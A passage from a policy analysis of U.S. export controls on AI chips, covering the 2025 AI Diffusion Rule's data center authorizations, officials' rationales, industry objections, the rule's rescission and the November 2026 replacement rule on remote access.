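BIS also allowed inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests), including by customers who rented chips to run their own models. BIS said it would prohibit this only if it put equivalent restrictions on data centers in the United States. VEUs also had to keep Tier 3 militaries and intelligence services from using the chips, and prevent uses that enabled human rights abuses, such as censorship or unlawful surveillance.

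The same chips can run both training and inference, so a count of chips would not have revealed a violation. BIS required VEUs to log how customers used their systems, but it would have seen the logs only if it requested them or inspected the site.

### What changed from the 2024 rule

Under its 2024 rule, BIS judged applications case by case (Federal Register, 2024). The Diffusion Rule replaced much of that discretion with a published list of requirements, especially for Universal applicants.

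| Term | Data Center VEU (2024) | Universal VEU (2025) | National VEU (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries covered | One | All outside Tier 3 | One |
| Added conditions | Set for each applicant | None at first approval, but possible in new countries | Possible |
| Security standard | "Relevant NIST standards" | FedRAMP High plus nine controls | FedRAMP High plus nine controls |
| Customer lists | Required | Not required | Required |
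| Plan to verify that chips stay in the country | Not specified | Not required | Required |
| Arrangement between governments | Unclear | Not required for approval | Required for companies from Tier 2 |

Some requirements became lighter for all companies. The half-yearly reports no longer had to describe how the operator and its customers were using the computing power. Applicants had to describe their relations only with governments and militaries in Tier 3 countries, which eased the burden on a state-owned Gulf company that did most of its business with its own government.

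The new conditions on investment, ownership and suppliers were stricter, or at least much more specific. Supplement No. 10 also applied many of its conditions to parents and subsidiaries that might have nothing to do with the data center, whereas in 2024 BIS had mostly asked how a company would run a particular site.

### Did the conditions favor American cloud companies?

The application process favored companies that could get Universal status. The American company needed one approval for some 150 countries, with a 30-day target, and did not need a customer list or an agreement between governments. The Emirati company needed a separate approval for each country and could not know all the conditions in advance. Its expansion also depended on its government's relations with Washington.

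Tier 1 companies in general had this advantage, not only American ones. A French or Japanese cloud company could apply for Universal status on the same terms, except that only American companies had to keep half their chips at home. American companies would have gained the most because the largest cloud companies are American.

The security standards were formally the same for both kinds of VEU, but the biggest American cloud companies would have found them easier to meet. They already sold services to federal agencies under FedRAMP High, so they had the necessary staff and paperwork and had worked with accredited assessors. When the rule came out, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company was confident it could comply with the security standards. Smith was an interested party, but Microsoft had more experience with those standards than most companies in Tier 2. A newcomer could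 qualify with a "credible plan" instead of a track record, but would still have had to build much of the necessary staff and paperwork from scratch.

The American companies' existing approvals covered particular services, mostly run from the United States, and would not automatically have covered a new site in the Gulf. The conditions on Chinese ties could also have caused difficulties for a company like Microsoft, which has a research laboratory in Beijing and would have had to examine its research partnerships there.

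The law firm Morrison Foerster described the application process as "extensive and intensive" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). It also wrote that National status was for companies not eligible for Universal status, a restriction that the rule does not contain. If the American company had applied for National status in the Emirates to exceed the 7 percent limit, it would have had to accept the same customer lists and location checks as its Emirati competitor.

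## Officials' reasons, the objections and the rescission

Biden administration officials gave two main reasons for controlling where companies built AI data centers. They wanted to keep American chips and the most capable models away from China's military, and they wanted the largest training sites to stay in the United States and closely allied countries.

### Keeping chips and models from China

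In a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce who ran the bureau, presented the September 2024 authorization as an exchange in which the bureau would support AI development abroad and the data centers would accept rigorous vetting and safeguards. Assistant Secretary Thea Rozman Kendler said in the same release that operators committed to the highest security standards would get easier access to American technology. Neither official mentioned a limit on quantity, and the 2024 rule had none.

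By December 2024, the White House was also thinking about quantities. Its special adviser for AI, Ben Buchanan, said the government would probably "have some thoughts on the number of chips", according to *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of an event at the think tank CSIS. He said the government wanted "above all" to keep chips from being diverted to China, and therefore wanted to know where chips were going and who was using them. He also accepted that American companies had good reasons to put some data centers abroad.

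Estevez described the military concern in more detail at a CSIS event on January 14, 2025, the day after the Diffusion Rule came out. According to the transcript, *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology* (2025), he said that AI could improve command and control, targeting, logistics and autonomous warfare, and that future models would help with cyberwarfare and biological development. He did not expect to stop China from building such models and called export controls "a hurdle, a bump in the path".

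Estevez named two risks at data centers outside the United States. Someone could steal a model's weights, or people in a hostile country could use the model remotely without owning any chips. The security conditions for VEUs dealt mostly with theft and did less about remote use.

Estevez mainly wanted to reassure people about the caps, saying that "normal business can go on". For example, a bank building a server farm for its own calculations would not need a license. He did not explain why BIS chose those levels for the caps.

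Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters that the rule would keep the most advanced AI technology from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partner countries. She added that "this is very hard, and no rule is perfect", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes*. Matthew Borman, the acting assistant secretary for export administration, said in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release that the same technology could go into weapons or serve civil society, so BIS wanted to create ways for trusted partners to use it.

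### Keeping the largest training sites close to home

National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan put more weight on where companies trained the most advanced models. He told reporters that the United States had spent hundreds of billions of dollars to bring back industries such as chips and batteries, and did not want AI training capacity to move abroad too. Buchanan had made the same comparison in December, saying the country had regretted sending chip manufacturing overseas.

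Sullivan also said many leading developers expected AI to exceed human abilities in fields from physics to electrical engineering "in the very near future", as Stoddart (2025) reported in *Biden admin to announce AI rule to 'enhance' national security*. If they were right, the country with the largest training sites would have a military as well as a commercial advantage. A senior official on the same call estimated that American models were 6 to 18 months ahead of China's.

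### Where the two reasons diverge

Stopping diversion to China does not by itself require a cap on chip exports to a friendly country. If BIS could check that a data center in Warsaw still had its chips and knew its customers, a second data center run to the same standard would add little risk. A cap is more useful where BIS can't check, because it limits how many chips could go missing. The country cap is consistent with this reasoning, since it applied to buyers without VEU status.

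Sullivan's argument about offshoring explains the limit on Universal VEUs better than the risk of chips reaching China does. An American cloud company with that status would already have passed the vetting, but it still had to keep half its chips in the United States, even though a chip in Japan is hardly more likely to reach China than a chip in Texas.

The offshoring argument is partly about industrial policy. When a reporter at CSIS asked Estevez about economic competition, he answered that BIS's legal authority concerned national security, but that economic and national security overlapped. A supporter of the limits could point to that overlap, since a foreign government might seize a large data center or cut off its electricity.

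Sullivan's aim also conflicted somewhat with Raimondo's promise to share the benefits. A Gulf government that wanted its own AI industry might have cared most about training the most advanced closed models, which its companies could not do without permission.

### Nvidia's complaint

Nvidia, which made many of the chips the rule covered, called it "sweeping overreach", according to Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies* (2025). The company said the Biden administration was trying to "rig market outcomes" and would put officials in control of how American companies designed and marketed their products. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, also credited the first Trump administration with laying the foundation for American success in AI, a week before Trump returned to office.

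A source at Nvidia told The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, that the rule would make it harder for countries such as the UAE to build computing capacity for ordinary uses, including gaming, health care and scientific research. Raimondo had told reporters that the rule would not affect gaming chips. Health care and research are better examples because hospitals and universities can use the same data-center chips as AI developers.

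Officials answered this kind of objection by pointing to the low-volume exception. The White House said the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders were small enough to qualify. A senior official said buyers in many countries had faced long delays even on orders of only 64 chips, and that the exception would remove the need for a license. Small buyers in the UAE, where every such order had needed a license since 2023, would have been better off.

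But a small share of orders can account for most of the chips sold. One order for 50,000 chips is as large as 500 orders for 100 each, so Nvidia could have lost a lot of sales even if the rule affected very few of its customers.

### Consultation, timing and staff

Trade groups also complained about how BIS had written the rule. John Neuffer, who led the Semiconductor Industry Association, said it was "rushed" and lacked "any meaningful input from industry". The National Foreign Trade Council supported the government's national security efforts but objected that BIS seemed to have bypassed standard rulemaking procedures. The Information Technology Industry Council asked the incoming administration to withdraw the rule.

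Raimondo replied that the Commerce Department had "taken pains" to consult industry and Congress. Sullivan said agencies had met multiple times over eight months and had taken private-sector input into account each time. Both sides could have been right, since officials can talk to companies for months without showing them a draft or the proposed caps.

BIS invited public comments for 120 days, until May 15, 2025, the day companies were due to start complying with most of the rule. Without a postponement, companies would have had to comply before BIS could act on all the comments.

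Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, called the rule a move "to try and jam President Trump", according to Axios' *Biden's last swing at AI chip rules* (2025). Estevez answered that new officials can lose months working out how to issue a rule, and that they would have time to adjust this one. Raimondo said she thought the next administration might change the rule after reading the comments. Another official called the controls bipartisan and noted that Republicans, including the chair of the House Select Committee on China, had asked for tighter limits on chip exports.

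Officials also argued that China would stockpile chips if they waited. One recalled that before strict controls took effect, Huawei had bought enough chips to supply its telecom base stations for years. This is a good reason not to publish a proposal and discuss it for a year. But BIS gave companies four months before most of the rule applied, which would also have given buyers in newly controlled countries time to stockpile.

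It is also doubtful that BIS had the staff to run the system. An official on the press call said that the bureau had enough resources to enforce the rule but could use more. At CSIS, Estevez said that BIS's budget had been essentially flat since 2010, apart from money for a new office dealing with technology supply chains, while its licensing work had at least doubled. He added that its computer system was so old that staff had to search by hand for some past licensing decisions. The Diffusion Rule would have added the country totals and the half-yearly chip counts to that workload.

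### Would Tier 2 countries turn to China?

Governments in Tier 2 could object that Washington had ranked them below other partners and capped their companies' purchases. Morrison Foerster later wrote that industry and American partners and allies had protested the rule's effects. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research group in Washington, warned that the rule would pressure countries to choose between the United States and China. He argued that this could alienate partners and strengthen China's position, and wanted Washington to seek a larger market share for American chips instead.

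Estevez said at CSIS that China had decided to develop its own chips long before the controls, and that the controls were only making this harder. That does not fully answer Castro's worry that buyers in other countries would turn to Chinese suppliers.

Gregory Allen, the CSIS researcher who interviewed Estevez, had a more direct answer. He had heard that SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer of Huawei's AI chips, was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers a month and that only 20 percent of the chips were usable. If so, a buyer who could not get American AI chips would probably get none. Estevez agreed. However, the figures were secondhand and were for late 2024, while the caps ran through 2027, which would have given Chinese manufacturers time to improve.

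### The supporters' case

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the rule "national security 101". The group wanted controls that also accounted for open models, which BIS had exempted.

The supporters' case depended on China's shortage of advanced chips. Allen pointed out that the head of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, had named export controls as the company's greatest challenge, ahead of money and staff. DeepSeek had nevertheless trained a competitive model on Nvidia's H800, a chip that the 2022 controls missed because BIS had set the performance threshold wrongly. This suggests that the controls were hurting Chinese developers, but that gaps in the controls reduced their effect. This evidence supports closing routes to China more than it supports limiting what a Swiss or Brazilian company could buy for itself.

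Sullivan said that the Diffusion Rule would also make smuggling and remote access harder and encourage partners to buy from trusted vendors. An official added that tracking the chips around the world would show BIS where to investigate. The Trump administration later pursued some of the same aims without a worldwide system of caps.

### The announcement of May 2025

In April 2025, seven Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the rule. They argued that it would burden American companies and push other countries toward "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes, according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a note by the law firm Jenner & Block.

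BIS announced the following month that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime. The announcement came 48 hours before companies would have had to comply, according to the risk research firm Kharon. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". It had also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement.

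These were largely the critics' arguments. But Jeffrey Kessler, Estevez's successor, still described the goal as sharing American AI technology with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries, as Raimondo might have. The Trump administration dropped the country caps and the limits on how much American companies could build abroad.

BIS issued three guidance documents at the same time, all focused mainly on China. One listed 11 warning signs and seven checks to help exporters spot buyers who might divert chips. Another warned that even storing or servicing Huawei's Ascend AI chips might break American law, because their makers had probably used American technology without permission. The third said exporters and cloud companies might need a license if they knew a customer was training AI models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in countries such as China. Jenner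 & Block said the guidance largely restated existing policy.

### Eighteen months without a replacement

The Diffusion Rule went unenforced after the announcement but was not repealed for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster wrote that it was unclear during this period whether some parts still applied, particularly those that had put earlier BIS guidance into the regulations.

The confusion also affected sales to Chinese companies abroad. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that exporters needed a license to sell advanced AI chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the buyer was. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that a gap in enforcement might have let such companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses, but Trump administration officials disputed that there had been a gap.

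Meanwhile, the administration negotiated over large orders. Its licenses for chips going to the UAE required the country to invest one dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The Commerce Department said officials were discussing how to formalize the approach behind its Middle East agreements, but denied that it was returning to the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous".

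The reported draft, which had some familiar features, would give quick approval to orders of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Buyers placing larger orders would have to disclose more about their business and might face American inspections. A company planning a cluster of 200,000 or more chips in one country would need security assurances from the host government and would have to invest in the United States.

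The draft would have applied to the 18 allied countries too, so buyers in Germany or Japan would have faced more paperwork than under the Diffusion Rule. The investment requirement was also new. BIS left the order sizes and the investment requirement out of its summary of the rule it issued in November 2026.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, when its new interim final rule took effect. The new rule removed the worldwide license requirement, the country tiers and caps, and the controls on model weights. It kept the manufacturing exception and the worldwide reach of American controls over certain foreign-made chips. Exporters could again send H100s to Poland or Switzerland without a license in most cases.

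BIS restored the earlier license requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include the Gulf states. It also applied them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States can receive chips in those five countries without a license if the exporter files reports. The reports are monthly, starting December 1, 2026, according to the investment newsletter article Gayed (2026), *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*.

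The 2026 rule's exemption favors American companies more directly than the Diffusion Rule did. In 2025, a Japanese cloud company could have applied for Universal status and built in Malaysia on nearly the same terms as an American competitor. Under the 2026 rule, the Japanese company's supplier needs a license for Malaysia, but the American company's supplier does not. The American company also no longer has to keep half its chips in the United States or limit its share in one country to 7 percent, so the exemption does not serve Sullivan's aim of preventing offshoring.

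The other major change concerns remote access. BIS had said since 2009 that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power over the cloud, according to a note by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips it could not legally import.

Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. BIS decides these applications case by case. Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work among sites that function as one network. BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

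The Bureau of Industry and Security also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new license requirements for chips. The threat gives Washington some of the leverage that the country caps were meant to provide, but it targets governments that allow evasion rather than most of the world.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule closed loopholes China had exploited for years. BIS is accepting comments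 until January 19, 2027, and may still revise the rule.

### What happened to the data center authorizations

The Universal and National authorizations ended with the Diffusion Rule. The status of the original 2024 Data Center VEU is less certain. BIS had rewritten that authorization in January 2025, so repealing the changes could have restored the earlier version or ended the data center program altogether.

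Gayed writes that BIS removed the "Data Center VEU framework" from the section of the regulations that governs validated end users. Read literally, this means the 2024 authorization is gone too. But Gayed also says BIS erased the program's "cap structure", which would fit a repeal of only the 2025 additions. Morrison Foerster's summary does not list the data center authorization among the parts BIS kept.

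If the authorization is gone, suppliers to a data center operator in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi have to apply for individual licenses, as they did before September 2024. The exemption for American companies would not help there, because it covers only the five newly added countries.
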